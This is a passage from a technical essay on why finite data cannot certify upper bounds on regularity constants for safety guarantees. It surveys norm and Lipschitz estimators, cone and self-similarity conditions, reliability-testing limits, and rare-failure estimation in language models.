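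Karvonen, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification for Gaussian Process Approximation*, show exactly what likelihood fitting does to the overall scale. With N noise-free samples, the fitted scale is

‖f̂‖ / √N.

A 95 percent band then has a half-width of 1.96 · ‖f̂‖/√N times P(x), whereas the simplest guaranteed band has a half-width of ‖f‖ times P(x). For sin(2πx), the multiplier of P(x) in the fitted band falls from 1.52 with 33 samples to 0.39 with 513, while the guaranteed band's multiplier stays at 4.50. Karvonen and colleagues prove that if f is in the RKHS, the fitted band can become too narrow by at most a factor that grows like √N, which they describe as being "slowly" overconfident at worst.

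In many cases the narrower band is harmless. Karvonen and colleagues prove that for sufficiently smooth functions, the error eventually shrinks faster than the fitted band. With 33 samples of sin(2πx), the fitted band midway between two samples extends about 0.27 on either side, while the largest actual error is about 0.02. Although the band looks overly cautious here, a spike of height 0.5 hidden between two samples would extend beyond it.

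### Simulating random functions

Tokmak and colleagues estimate the norm by asking what norms are typical of functions that fit the data. Their method has the following steps:

1. Generate 1,000 random functions, each a weighted sum of about 500 bumps. Some of the bumps sit at the sampled points, with weights that make the function fit the measurements. The rest have random centers, and random weights between −1 and 1.
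2. Compute the norm of each function, which is easy because all the weights are known.
3. Discard the largest norms, roughly 78 of them at the settings used in the experiments, and take the largest one left as B.

A neural network gives a separate estimate of the norm, and the algorithm keeps B at or above that estimate. The guarantee doesn't depend on this network.

The guarantee is that, with 99 percent confidence, B is at least the true norm with probability at least 90 percent. The 99 percent allows for the chance that the 1,000 random functions are an unlucky set. The proof assumes that, given the data, the true norm and the simulated norms are independent draws from one distribution. If so, the true norm is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 1,001 norms. It exceeds B only if it is among the top 79, which happens about 8 percent of the time. An earlier version of the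 method, in *PACSBO*, assumed instead that the average simulated norm is at least as large as the true one.

In a test on 200 functions with known norms, the method underestimated the norm for two, or 1 percent, while its guarantee allows about 10 percent. Tokmak and colleagues also compared it with SafeOpt on a function with a norm of 5. SafeOpt made unsafe tests when they set its assumed norm to 1, and it did not find the best setting in the available time when they set it to 25. Their algorithm stayed safe and found the best setting. It also made no unsafe tests in six simulated control tasks or in 30 trials on a real pendulum that a motor keeps upright.

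The 200 test functions closely resembled the simulated ones. Tokmak and colleagues built both as sums of hundreds of bumps at random centers, apparently with the same kernel and length scale. The main difference is that they rescaled the test functions to have norms between 1 and 10.

A rough calculation suggests that this difference made the test easier. Without noise, each simulated function is the interpolant f̂ plus a remainder that is zero at every sample, and its squared norm is the sum of the squared norms of these two parts. With about 500 random weights between −1 and 1, the squared norm of the remainder averages about 500/3, or 167, times the average of P(x)² over the input space. For a test function with norm c, the remainder's squared norm averages about c² times the same average of P(x)², and c² was at most 100. So the simulated functions typically had larger remainders than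 even the roughest test functions, regardless of the number of samples.

B will be far too low if the function has a narrow hazard that lies between two samples. Under the kernel in these experiments, a smooth dip of depth 0.5 and half-width 0.01 adds about 310 to the function's squared norm. With 20 evenly spaced samples between 0 and 1, the average of P(x)² is only about 0.01, so the simulated remainders add about 2 to ‖f̂‖².

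Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, writing that in practice nobody has access to the distribution from which nature drew f, and that by generating random functions they "impose a prior on f". They argue that SafeOpt's fixed norm bound also imposes prior knowledge, and that their version at least adjusts as data arrive. This improves on guessing a single number, but the stated probabilities hold only if the prior is right, and in their tests they drew the true functions from nearly the same prior.

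They also estimate norms on small cubes around the samples rather than on the whole input space. They expect f to be roughest in the unsafe regions, so a global norm would make the search needlessly cautious within the safe ones. Their example is a system that multiplies its distance from equilibrium by a constant a at every step. At a = 0.9999 the distance shrinks, and at a = 1.0001 it grows exponentially. A local norm is smaller if the cube leaves out such a boundary. If the boundary lies inside the cube but beyond the samples, the estimate has to account for a change that the data don't yet show.

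### Extrapolating the norm

Wenzel and colleagues estimate the norm of f from how ‖f̂‖ grows as samples accumulate. Earlier work had fitted curves to this growth without a theory of the curve's shape. Wenzel and colleagues prove that for kernels of finite smoothness, such as the Matérn kernels, the norm of f − f̂ shrinks at least as fast as a power of h if f is somewhat smoother than the RKHS requires. Here h is the greatest distance from any point in the input space to its nearest sample. The user doesn't need to know the power in advance.

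Their first algorithm computes ‖f̂‖² on a series of ever finer grids and fits the curve

c − c′ · h^β

to the results. As h shrinks to zero, the curve rises to c, so √c is the estimate of the norm. For sin(2πx) with 9, 17 and 33 samples, the squared norms are 16.33, 19.20 and 19.97. The first increase is 3.68 times the second. If later increases keep shrinking by this factor, they add up to 0.29, which gives c = 20.26 and an estimated norm of 4.502. The true norm is 4.499, so the extrapolation removes about 90 percent of the remaining error.

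The second algorithm is meant to give an upper bound. It starts from the interpolant on the coarsest grid and measures the norm of the change in the interpolant from each grid to the next. It fits a power law to these changes, extrapolates it to infinitely many finer grids, and adds the squares of all the changes to the squared norm of the first interpolant. The derivation uses an upper limit on each change, but the algorithm replaces that limit with a least-squares curve. This curve can fall below some of the observed changes, so the result need not be an upper bound.

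Wenzel and colleagues tested both algorithms on six functions of one variable with up to 513 samples, using three Matérn kernels. One function has an infinite norm under the two smoother kernels, which leaves 16 cases with a known finite norm. The first algorithm came within about 0.1 percent of the true norm in every case and underestimated it in three. The second came within about 0.5 percent.

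The paper states that the second algorithm "always provides an upper bound", but its results table contradicts this. For sin(2πx) with the Matérn 0 kernel, the supposed upper bound is 4.49873 and the true norm is 4.49880. An error of 0.0016 percent would hardly affect an error band in practice, but it shows that the result is an estimate, not a guaranteed bound. More data would have revealed the error, because the interpolant through 1,025 evenly spaced samples, including both ends of the interval, has a norm of about 4.49877, which is above the supposed bound.

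Wenzel and colleagues acknowledge that with finitely many samples their algorithms are "to some extent heuristic". They compare this to using the normal distribution for a finite sample because the central limit theorem justifies it for an infinite one. The theorem about f − f̂ also contains an unknown constant that depends on f, so the user can't tell from it whether the grids are fine enough for the trend to continue. For example, adding 0.1·sin(256πx) to sin(2πx) changes none of the values on an evenly spaced grid of 513 points that includes both ends, or on the coarser grids within it. The interpolants therefore stay the same, as does the extrapolated norm of about 4.5, but the true norm rises to about 57. The new function is infinitely differentiable, so it satisfies the theorem's smoothness condition.

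The method also needs noise-free measurements on a dense grid, which limits it to a few input variables. The tests with two inputs used up to 81 points along each axis, or 6,561 in all. The same density with six inputs would take about 280 billion points. The theory doesn't yet cover the Gaussian kernel.

These requirements are easiest to meet when a computer can evaluate f safely. Wenzel and colleagues apply the method to a chemical reactor controller that solves an optimization problem at every step. They want to replace it with a faster approximation and guarantee that the approximation stays close to the original. The first algorithm estimated the controller's norm at 45.96. With that value, an error band around an interpolant through 50 random points contained the true controller output at all 10,000 points of a test grid. The true norm is unknown, so this result supports the band at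 the grid points but doesn't show that 45.96 is high enough. Still, the user can evaluate this controller as often as necessary without endangering anyone, which isn't possible for a safety function whose low values represent accidents.

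## The circularity and the assumptions that break it

Every method that turns finite data into an upper bound on a regularity constant adds a second-order assumption, meaning an assumption about how the function or its slopes behave between samples. This creates the circularity problem, which has four steps:

1. A safety guarantee such as the safe-radius rule needs an upper bound on a regularity constant of f.
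2. Finite data give such a bound only with the help of a second-order assumption.
3. That assumption itself limits how f can vary between the samples.
4. The same data can't certify the assumption.

The guarantee therefore depends on a limit on variation that the data do not establish.

Step 1 applies to guarantees that cover every situation. A bound on the share of unsafe situations needs no regularity constant, so the circularity doesn't arise when such a bound is enough. Step 2 follows from the impossibility proofs, which construct functions with a steep spike between the samples.

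For step 3, suppose the data and an assumption A together imply that L is at most U. Then A must rule out every function that fits the data but is steeper than U somewhere, including any function with a spike that steep between two samples. Even if A is stated as a claim about the distribution of slopes or the growth of a norm, it limits how much the function can vary where it hasn't been measured. If A is probabilistic, it must at least make such spikes improbable.

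Step 4 follows from step 2. Suppose some test could certify A from the same noisy data, with at most a 5 percent chance of passing when A is false. The user could then report U when the test passes and infinity when it fails. If U is a valid upper bound whenever A is true, this rule's output is valid with at least 95 percent probability for every Lipschitz function. But any rule with that guarantee must return infinity at least 95 percent of the time. So the test passes at most 5 percent of the time, even when A is true, which is no better than passing 5 percent of cases at random.

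### What each estimator assumes

The largest observed slope, corrected for noise, is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, so it needs no second-order assumption. *Identification of nonlinear controllers from data* (2013) proves that an estimate of this kind converges to the true constant as the number of samples goes to infinity, but this gives no upper bound for any finite sample. The methods below seek more than a lower bound, and each needs a further assumption.

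| Method | What has to be true for the result to be an upper bound | What the user chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Lines fitted in small cells, plus a margin (Huang and colleagues) | No second partial derivative exceeds K | K |
| Largest slope times a safety factor | L is at most r times the largest observed slope | r |
| Rounding up the largest slope (Malherbe and Vayatis) | Sufficiently steep pairs are common enough for the sample to include one | The list of possible constants |
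| Smoothed slopes (Chakrabarty and colleagues) | The steepest sampled slopes are close enough to L for the smoothing to reach it | Bump width and threshold |
| Extreme-value method (Wood and Zhang) | The batch maxima already follow a reverse Weibull distribution that ends at L | Batch size and number of batches |
| Random functions (Tokmak and colleagues) | The true norm and the simulated norms come from one distribution | Number of bumps and range of weights |
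| Extrapolated norm (Wenzel and colleagues) | The growth of the norm already follows its long-run trend | The series of grids |

A user who has to enter K or r at least knows that the result depends on it. The last three methods require only settings that look technical, so users can more easily overlook how much these methods assume.

### The regress on x²

The earlier example of x² on the interval from 0 to 1 shows how one assumption leads to another. On the grid with spacing 0.1, a limit of 2 on the second derivative justifies a margin of half that limit times the spacing, or 0.1. Adding this margin to the observed slope of 1.9 gives a certified bound of 2.0.

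The bound of 2 on the second derivative also needs support. The observed slopes increase by 0.2 from each cell to the next, and dividing by the spacing gives an estimate of 2. But this is only an average, and the second derivative could be larger at some points. If the third derivative is at most M₃, the second derivative is at most 2 + 0.1·M₃. With M₃ = 10, that gives a bound of 3 on the second derivative and 2.05 on L. The bound on the third derivative then needs support from a bound on the fourth, and so on.

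The data cannot end the regress at any order of derivative. The function x² + 0.1·sin(10πx) equals x² at all eleven grid points, but its Lipschitz constant is about 5.14, its second derivative reaches about 101 and its third about 3,100. It has derivatives of every order, and the data cannot distinguish any of them from those of x².

Assuming that f is a polynomial of degree ten or less would stop the regress, because eleven points determine such a polynomial exactly. But that assumption is far stronger, and the eleven measurements can't confirm it either. Some polynomial of degree eleven is zero at all eleven points, and adding any multiple of it to x² leaves the data unchanged.

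*Nonlinear system identification in Sobolev spaces* gives a practical example of one step in this regress. It assumes that an unknown function and its derivatives are all Lipschitz continuous, which reduces the worst-case error of its model. It then proposes estimating the constants for the derivatives from the data. Assuming that finite constants exist is reasonable for many physical systems, but calculating a numerical error bound requires their values.

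### Whether the circle is vicious

In the example, the certified 2.0 follows without any measurements from assuming that f is a probability whose second derivative is at most 2. If the slope at some point were s, the slope elsewhere could be lower by at most twice the distance from that point. Over the whole interval, f would then rise by at least s − 1. A probability can't rise by more than 1, so s is at most 2.

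The critic can also point out that the assumption rules out narrow dips. In otherwise flat surroundings, a smooth dip of depth 0.5 and half-width w needs a second derivative that reaches at least 2/w², so a limit of 200 excludes any such dip with a half-width below 0.1. Someone who doubts the Lipschitz bound is probably worried about these dips, and won't be reassured by an assumption that there are none unless they have a separate reason to believe it.

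The best reply is that data can lower the bound on L if the user assumes a limit on curvature, but not if the user assumes a limit on slope. With no data, the same curvature limit of 200 implies only that L is at most 20. With 101 exact measurements of x², the bound falls to 1.99 + 1, or 2.99. If the user had instead assumed directly that L is at most 20, the same measurements could not have lowered the bound, because a spike with a slope of 20 still fits between them.

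Errors in the second-order assumption also matter less as data accumulate. With 101 measurements, doubling the assumed limit on curvature from 200 to 400 raises the bound on L from 2.99 to 3.99. With 1,001 measurements, it raises the bound only from about 2.10 to 2.20. By contrast, more measurements don't reduce the error in a constant the user assumes directly. One limit on curvature can also cover many functions with different slopes. For example, x² and x² + 5x have the same second derivative, but their Lipschitz constants are 2 and 7.

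The reply shows that the inference is not logically circular, because a limit of 200 on the second derivative doesn't imply that L is at most 2.99 without the data. But the support for the conclusion is viciously circular if the user's only reason for choosing 200 is that these same samples look smooth. Independent support for the limit would avoid this problem.

### Cone conditions

A limit of 200 has to be right in absolute terms, but the data may give little idea of the correct order of magnitude. Numerical analysts have found a condition that doesn't need an absolute limit. *The Cost of Deterministic, Adaptive, Automatic Algorithms* (Clancy, Ding and colleagues, 2013) studies programs that automatically determine how many times to evaluate a function. The usual theory covers a "ball" of functions, whose roughness is at most some fixed number. The paper instead uses a "cone" of functions,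 whose roughness can be any size as long as it is not too large relative to something the program can measure.

For a function on the interval from 0 to 1, let D be the largest difference between its slope at any point and its average slope, f(1) − f(0). The cone with constant τ contains every function that satisfies

largest |f″(x)| ≤ τ · D.

The program computes an observed version of D from the slopes between neighboring grid points. With spacing h, the true D exceeds the observed one by at most h/2 times the largest second derivative. The cone condition limits that derivative to τ·D, so

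D ≤ (observed D) / (1 − τh/2),

provided that τh is less than 2. The unknown D appeared on both sides of the inequality, and the program could solve for it. Adding |f(1) − f(0)| then gives an upper bound on L.

For x² with spacing 0.1, the average slope is 1 and the observed slopes range from 0.1 to 1.9, so the observed D is 0.9. With τ = 2, the bound on D is 0.9/0.9 = 1, and L is at most 2.0. This is the same result as before, but it doesn't require an absolute limit on the second derivative. With a more cautious τ of 10, the bound on L is 2.8. If the function is multiplied by 1,000, the bound is too, whereas a fixed limit of 2 on the second derivative would be wrong.

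The condition has to exclude some spikes, because otherwise it would contradict the impossibility proofs. On a flat background, it excludes every isolated bump narrower than 4/τ, however shallow or deep. The grid spacing must be less than 2/τ, so at least one sample lands inside every isolated bump the cone allows. For τ = 10, the narrowest allowed bump is 0.4 wide. A smooth version of the dip between 0.84 and 0.86 is in the cone only if τ is at least 200.

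This is a problem for safety functions, many of which may be nearly flat wherever anyone has sampled. If all 101 measurements on a grid with spacing 0.01 equal 0.9, the observed D is zero, and for any τ below 200 the formula certifies that L = 0 and f is exactly 0.9 everywhere. The proof is correct, but it relies entirely on the assumption that f has no narrow dips.

Clancy and colleagues tested their program on 10,000 random bumps of height 1, with widths from 0.0004 to 0.4. It had to reproduce each bump to within 10⁻⁸ everywhere. With an initial τ of 10, it returned a wrong answer without any warning for 74 percent of the bumps. That share fell to 43 percent for τ = 100 and 12 percent for τ = 1,000. The program succeeded for every function that was in its final cone and within its budget of ten million evaluations.

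In a similar test on computing areas under curves, the silent failure rate was again 12 percent for τ = 1,000. Three standard MATLAB routines failed silently on between 71 and 92 percent of the bumps. The bumps were a hard test for all of these programs because most were narrow and the rest of the function was flat.

Clancy and colleagues acknowledge that a spiky function can fool any such program. They object that, for the standard routines, no theory explains what went wrong when this happens. Under a cone condition, the explanation is that the function was too rough relative to its D. The data can also show that τ is too small. For x², the eleven grid values rule out every τ below 2. When the program finds that its τ is ruled out, it raises τ to twice the smallest value consistent with the data. But a function can pass this check and still lie outside the cone, so the program may still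 return a wrong answer.

Someone therefore has to choose τ. *Adaptive Multidimensional Integration Based on Rank-1 Lattices* (2014) extends the approach to functions of many variables, using a cone that limits how the function's Fourier coefficients behave. It says that the best values of the cone's parameters "may be hard to determine". Still, a designer may find it easier to name the narrowest plausible hazard than the steepest plausible slope. A designer who knows that hazards are at least 0.04 wide could set τ to 100 without knowing how deep they are.

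### Self-similar functions

The cone calculation needs exact values of f. For noisy data, statisticians found a comparable condition while trying to construct confidence bands that become narrower when f is smooth, without knowing in advance how smooth it is. Low's theorem rules out such bands in general.

Their condition uses wavelets, which split a function into a coarse outline and details at successively finer levels. Details at level j are about 2^(−j) wide, and if f has smoothness s, their height is at most about M·2^(−js). M is called the Hölder norm, and for s = 1 it plays nearly the same role as a Lipschitz constant.

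Bull (2011), in *Honest adaptive confidence bands and self-similar functions*, calls a function self-similar if

‖details of f from level j to level ρj‖ ≥ ε · M for every j ≥ j₀,

where the bars denote the Hölder norm of that part of the function. At the starting level j₀, the coarse outline counts as well. The user chooses ε, a fraction between 0 and 1, and ρ, a whole number. The condition requires f to be at least ε times as rough over each such range of levels as it is at its roughest.

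Noisy data can reveal the coarse details of f but not the finest ones. Self-similarity makes it possible to bound M from the coarse details alone, because the condition at level j₀ implies that M is at most 1/ε times the norm of the coarse part. For example, if s is known and j₀ = 4, ρ = 2 and ε = 0.1, the coarse part includes details between 1/16 and 1/256 wide. If the data show that its norm is at most 2, then M is at most 20. Bull's method also estimates s, by comparing the coarse details with the finest ones that can be distinguished from the noise.

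Giné and Nickl (2010), in *Confidence bands in density estimation*, had used a stricter condition. In Bull's restatement, the combined height of all details finer than level j must lie between b₁·2^(−js) and b₂·2^(−js) for every j beyond some point. *Concentration Inequalities and Confidence Bands for Needlet Density Estimators* (2011) interprets this as requiring f to be no smoother than its exponent s implies. Bull's version allows the details to vanish over a range of levels, provided they reappear by level ρj.

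Under this condition, Bull constructs a band that needs no prior bound on M. Its width shrinks at the best possible rate for the true smoothness, up to a chosen maximum. The band is also "honest", which means that the sample size needed to bring its coverage close to the promised level doesn't depend on which of the allowed functions is true. Bull proves that the condition is close to the weakest that could work. If the gap between rough levels may grow even slightly faster, no band can adapt in this way, even if the user knows M.

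The excluded functions again include narrow hazards. One example is a safety function that is 0.9 everywhere except for a dip to 0.4 with a half-width of 1/4096. Details at levels 4 to 8 are much wider than the dip, so it barely affects them. For s = 1, the norm of the coarse part is very roughly 1/256 of the norm at the dip's scale. With ε = 0.1, the function is not self-similar, and a bound computed from the coarse part would be far too low. With ε = 0.001, the function would probably qualify, but the bound on M would then be 1,000 times the coarse norm.

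Giné and Nickl argue that the functions their method can't handle are negligible. They show that these functions form a "nowhere dense" set, which means that every region of the space of functions contains a smaller region with none of them. Bull proves the same for functions that violate self-similarity for every choice of ε and ρ. He adds that such functions have probability zero if the sizes of all details are drawn at random, independently and uniformly up to the maximum for their level.

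These results are weaker support for a safety guarantee than they seem. A user has to fix ε and ρ, and the functions excluded by a particular choice are not negligible. For example, the function with the dip is self-similar for a small enough ε. Bull's random functions also have full-size details at every level and in every place, unlike a function that is flat nearly everywhere and has one narrow hazard.

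Bull suggests that ε and ρ could be set from knowledge of the field or by convention, like the 95 percent confidence level, but leaves open whether this would work in practice. The comparison is misleading in a safety setting. People can agree on a confidence level because it expresses how much error they will tolerate, but whether f satisfies the condition for ε = 0.1 is a fact about f.

*On adaptive inference and confidence bands* (2012) studies an easier problem, in which f belongs to one of two known smoothness classes. The paper shows that even then, honest adaptive bands exist if and only if one can use the data to distinguish the rougher functions from the smoother ones. Bull points out that this condition excludes fewer functions as data accumulate, so the band is eventually valid for each function. But the sample size at which this happens depends on the unknown f, so the user can't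 tell whether they have reached it.

### Assumptions that data can refute but not verify

Engineers who work on set-membership identification accept this limitation from the start. In *Set Membership identification of nonlinear systems*, Milanese and Novara (2004) assume only a bound γ on the unknown system's gradient and a bound on the noise. They then consider the set of all functions that satisfy the gradient bound and fit the measurements to within the noise bound. If this set is empty, the data refute the assumptions. Otherwise, Milanese and Novara call the assumptions "validated".

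They define that word narrowly. They write that one can only "check if prior assumptions are invalidated by the data". Citing the philosopher Karl Popper, they add that future data may still refute assumptions that present data have validated. *Control of nonlinear systems* (2014) gives the same definition and the same warning.

For x² on the grid with spacing 0.1, exact measurements refute γ = 1.8, because the observed slope of 1.9 is steeper. They validate γ = 2 and γ = 2,000, which are true, but also γ = 1.95, which is false. If the noise bound is 0.05, even γ = 1.4 passes, because noise could account for part of the observed slope. Milanese and Novara plot the smallest γ that passes for each noise bound, and this curve separates refuted pairs of bounds from validated ones. The data set no upper limit on γ, since raising it never makes an assumption fail the test.

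The user still has to choose a point above the curve. Milanese and Novara recommend setting the noise bound from what is known about the measuring equipment, and estimating the gradient from the data or from a neural network fitted to them. In the lecture slides *Set Membership identification of nonlinear models*, Novara suggests combining the curve with a measure of accuracy. These are sensible ways to build a good model, but they don't turn a validated γ into a certificate, because the curve is only a lower bound and the chosen γ may be just above it.

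Passing many tests is still evidence that f is safe, but its strength depends on which hazards the tests could have exposed. Suppose someone thinks that f is either flat or has a dip that each random sample hits with probability 0.02. If 300 samples all miss, the odds of a dip fall by a factor of about 430. If the probability of hitting the dip is instead 0.00002, the same 300 misses reduce the odds by only 0.6 percent. The tests are therefore strong evidence against wide hazards but almost none against narrow ones. The user would need a prior belief about how narrow hazards tend to be to combine these results into one probability that f is safe, and that prior is another second-order assumption.

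A track record across similar systems can support a limit on the second derivative if engineers know those systems' functions from something other than samples, such as exact formulas. If 59 similar systems drawn at random from a population all satisfy a limit of 200, then with 95 percent confidence at most 5 percent of the population violates it. But if engineers know the 59 systems only from samples, they know only that the samples did not refute the limit, which doesn't establish that the systems satisfy it.

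### The comparison with induction

This circularity resembles a problem David Hume described in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He argued that every inference from experience assumes that the future will resemble the past, and that trying to prove this assumption from experience would be circular because the proof would rely on it. The second-order assumption plays a similar role, but for untested situations rather than the future.

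The circularity problem is more than Hume's problem of induction in mathematical form, so safety engineers can't ignore it the way everyone ignores Hume's. The impossibility proofs already assume a good deal of uniformity, namely that f never changes, the noise has a known distribution, and all samples are independent draws from one source. Under these assumptions, data can certify a limit on the share of unsafe situations but not an upper bound on L.

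John Norton's "A Material Theory of Induction" (2003) fits the engineering case more closely. Norton, a philosopher of science, argues that particular facts about the subject, rather than any universal rule, make an inductive inference good. A few samples of bismuth that melt at 271 °C support the conclusion that all bismuth does, because samples of a chemical element generally share their physical properties. An inference of the same form from a few samples of wax is unsupported, because "wax" covers many different mixtures.

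By the same reasoning, eleven smooth-looking measurements may support a Lipschitz bound for one system and not for another. If f is the temperature along a metal bar, facts about how heat spreads make a narrow spike between the samples implausible. If f is the chance that a complicated program avoids a crash, there may be no comparable fact. Norton accepts that such background facts need inductive support of their own, and so on. He argues that this regress is not obviously vicious, because each step relies on specific facts that people can investigate separately. In the regress on x², however, every step, from the second derivative to the third and beyond, relies on the same eleven numbers.

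## How rare hazards defeat estimation

Rare hazards can defeat estimation in ordinary systems in the same way as the steep spike between samples in the impossibility proofs, even if real systems seldom contain such spikes. The dangerous region may be small, and a trial shows whether an accident happened, not how likely it was. A careful agent also avoids the places where risk rises, so it collects little data there, and the worst cases may have a cause that never appears in ordinary data.

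### Small regions in many dimensions

Suppose a situation has ten inputs, each between 0 and 1. Dividing every axis into ten intervals gives 10¹⁰ cells with sides of 0.1, so testing each cell once requires ten billion tests. At 1,000 tests per second, that takes about 116 days. Testing at random points takes about 24 times as long to reach every cell, because many points land in cells already tested.

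Even a test at the center of every cell leaves gaps, because the corners are 0.158 from the center and the safe radius in the earlier example with L = 2 was only 0.05. A grid that puts every situation within 0.05 of a test needs about 10¹⁵ points.

These counts are too pessimistic if the hazard depends on only a few of the inputs. A region that spans a tenth of the range in two inputs, whatever the other eight are, has a probability of 0.01, so 299 random tests have a 95 percent chance of hitting it. Failures can also cluster. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tests language models on school math problems with varying numbers and finds that a small set of inputs causes failures at disproportionately high rates. It uses this pattern to estimate error rates between 0.01 and 0.1 percent with a relative standard error of about 1 percent. At the lower rate, plain random sampling would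 need about 100 million trials for the same precision. This method requires fewer trials only if it finds the clusters, which is easier when failures are common enough to show a pattern.

### Outcomes instead of risks

Even a test in the right place shows only whether a catastrophe occurred, not how likely it was.

Suppose two situations have risks p₁ = 0.0001 and p₂ = 0.0002, and someone runs n independent trials in each. For small risks, the difference between the two observed catastrophe rates has a standard error of about √((p₁ + p₂)/n). At the 5 percent significance level, an observed difference counts as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen 80 percent of the time, which statisticians call 80 percent power, the true difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives

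n = 2.80² · (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)² ≈ 235,000.

The two situations together need 470,000 trials, of which about 70 end in catastrophe.

All this effort establishes only that the risks differ. If the situations are 0.05 apart, the slope of risk between them is 0.002, and estimating that slope to within 20 percent takes about 2.9 million trials in each. A Lipschitz constant also depends on pairs of situations that are very close together, whose risks are even harder to tell apart. If two situations are a tenth as far apart and the slope is the same, their risks differ by 0.00001, and detecting that difference takes about 16.5 million trials in each. With only 1,000 trials in each of the original two situations, there is a 74 percent chance of observing no catastrophes, in which case the estimated slope is zero.

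Large differences in risk are much easier to detect. A similar calculation shows that about 70 trials in each situation can distinguish a risk of 1 in 10 from 1 in 10,000, although about seven of the trials in the riskier situation would end in catastrophe. So someone who tests both sides of a steep rise in risk will notice it quickly. Small differences still matter when an agent makes many decisions. Over 1,000 situations, a risk of 1 in 10,000 in each adds up to a 9.5 percent chance of catastrophe, and a risk of 2 in 10,000 adds up to 18 percent.

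Plaut and colleagues mention that an agent may sometimes detect close calls. If these are 100 times as common as catastrophes, the rates to compare become 1 percent and 2 percent, which takes about 2,300 trials in each situation, far fewer than comparing catastrophe rates directly would take. But this works only if the ratio of close calls to catastrophes is the same in both situations, and the ratio may change where a new hazard begins.

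### Data from the safe side

An agent that avoids danger collects its data where the risk is low, and there the risk usually changes slowly too. Tokmak and colleagues' system, which multiplies its distance from equilibrium by a constant a at every step, shows how misleading such data can be. If the system starts at a distance of 1, then after 100,000 steps it is 0.000045 from equilibrium with a = 0.9999 and about 22,000 from it with a = 1.0001. An agent that tries settings 0.0001 apart and stops at 0.9999 measures a slope of at most about 0.45 in the final distance with respect to a. Between 0.9999 and 1.0001, that slope averages about 110 million. Short runs don't help locate the boundary at a = 1, since after 1,000 steps the two distances are only 0.90 and 1.11.

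The same thing happens with a smooth rise in risk. Suppose the risk in situation x is

r(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − 0.5)/0.02)),

which climbs from nearly 0 to nearly 1 around x = 0.5. Its slope is r(1 − r)/0.02, with a maximum of 12.5 where r is one half. An agent that accepts a risk of at most 0.001 stops at x = 0.362, where the slope is only 0.05. If it accepts at most 0.0001, it never sees a slope above 0.005. The more careful the agent is, the flatter its data look.

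Suppose the agent enters L = 0.05 into the safe-radius rule, with a threshold of h = 0.99. At x = 0.362, f = 0.999, so the computed safe radius is (0.999 − 0.99)/0.05 = 0.18. The rule then allows the agent to move to x = 0.542, where the risk is 89 percent. More data from below 0.362 wouldn't change this, because 0.05 is the correct constant for that region.

An agent that knew the shape of the curve could locate the danger without going near it. For this function, the logarithm of r/(1 − r) is a straight line in x. The exact risks at two points, 0.000045 at x = 0.30 and 0.00091 at x = 0.36, determine that line and show that the risk reaches one half at x = 0.5. However, the agent would have to know that the line stays straight beyond its data, which is a second-order assumption.

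### A different cause in the tail

Extrapolation also fails if the worst cases have a different cause from the rest. Suppose a machine's largest positioning error on an ordinary day exceeds t millimeters with probability e^(−t). On one day in 100,000, a sensor fails and the error reaches at least 20 millimeters. A test of 1,000 days has a 99 percent chance of including no sensor failure. From such a test, an analyst who works out the ordinary-day distribution exactly will predict a 0.2 percent chance of an error of at least 20 millimeters in the next million machine-days. The true chance is over 99.99 percent, because about ten of those days will include a sensor failure.

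The analyst made no statistical mistake, and a few thousand more ordinary days would only make the prediction look more secure. The same can happen with slopes. If risk mostly changes gradually but a program overflows at certain inputs, a tail fitted to the gradual slopes contains no information about the overflow, though an engineer might find it by reading the code.

### The limits of reliability testing

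Reliability engineers worked out decades ago how long it takes to test for rare failures. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered flight software whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. At that rate, the average time to the first failure is ten billion hours, so a test would take more than a million years on one computer, or 114 years on 10,000.

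They also examined whether redundancy could avoid such tests. If two independently written programs each fail in one hour out of 100,000, and their failures are independent, both fail together in one hour out of ten billion. But programmers often make mistakes in the same difficult places. Showing that joint failures are as rare as independence implies would require measuring the joint failure rate, which takes as long as the original test.

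Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose a system has a constant but unknown failure rate, and the assessor begins with no preference among possible rates. After t hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another s hours is

t / (t + s).

Ten years without a failure therefore give only an even chance of ten more without one, and 99.9 percent confidence for only the next 3.7 days. An assessor who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion failure-free hours, which takes about 114,000 years. Anyone who claims such reliability after a short test must be relying mostly on what they believed before the test.

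Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this kind of calculation to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the actual death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. These figures are for the average over all roads and conditions. Estimating a slope of risk would require separate rates for, say, light and heavy rain, and each rate would take hundreds of millions of miles to estimate.

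In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Strigini and colleagues (2020) found that prior knowledge can substantially reduce the required mileage if the car's design gives strong reasons to expect safety before road testing. They also warned against extrapolating from the declining number of times human drivers have to take over, because that trend doesn't support a claim about accidents.

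AI systems reach the same limits sooner because so many people use them. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that events nobody observed during development are likely to become prominent in deployment. If a model answers a million queries a day, a harmful output with a one-in-a-million chance per query occurs once a day on average, but typical tests are far too small to reveal it. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites an evaluation that found no cases of one kind of misbehavior in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, this shows only that the rate is below about 0.11 percent.

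### Estimating rare outputs without waiting for them

Language models are a favorable case for improving estimates of rare hazards, because each run takes little compute, developers can inspect a model's internal calculations, and a harmful answer in a laboratory injures nobody. Researchers can also check their estimates by running the model many times when the true rates are not too low.

Wu and Hilton (2024) set up such a check in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used three small models with one to four layers and eight ways of generating random inputs. The task was to estimate how often a model's top prediction would be a given token (a word or piece of a word). They established the true rates with about 4.3 billion random inputs and chose tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use only 65,536 model runs,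 so plain sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

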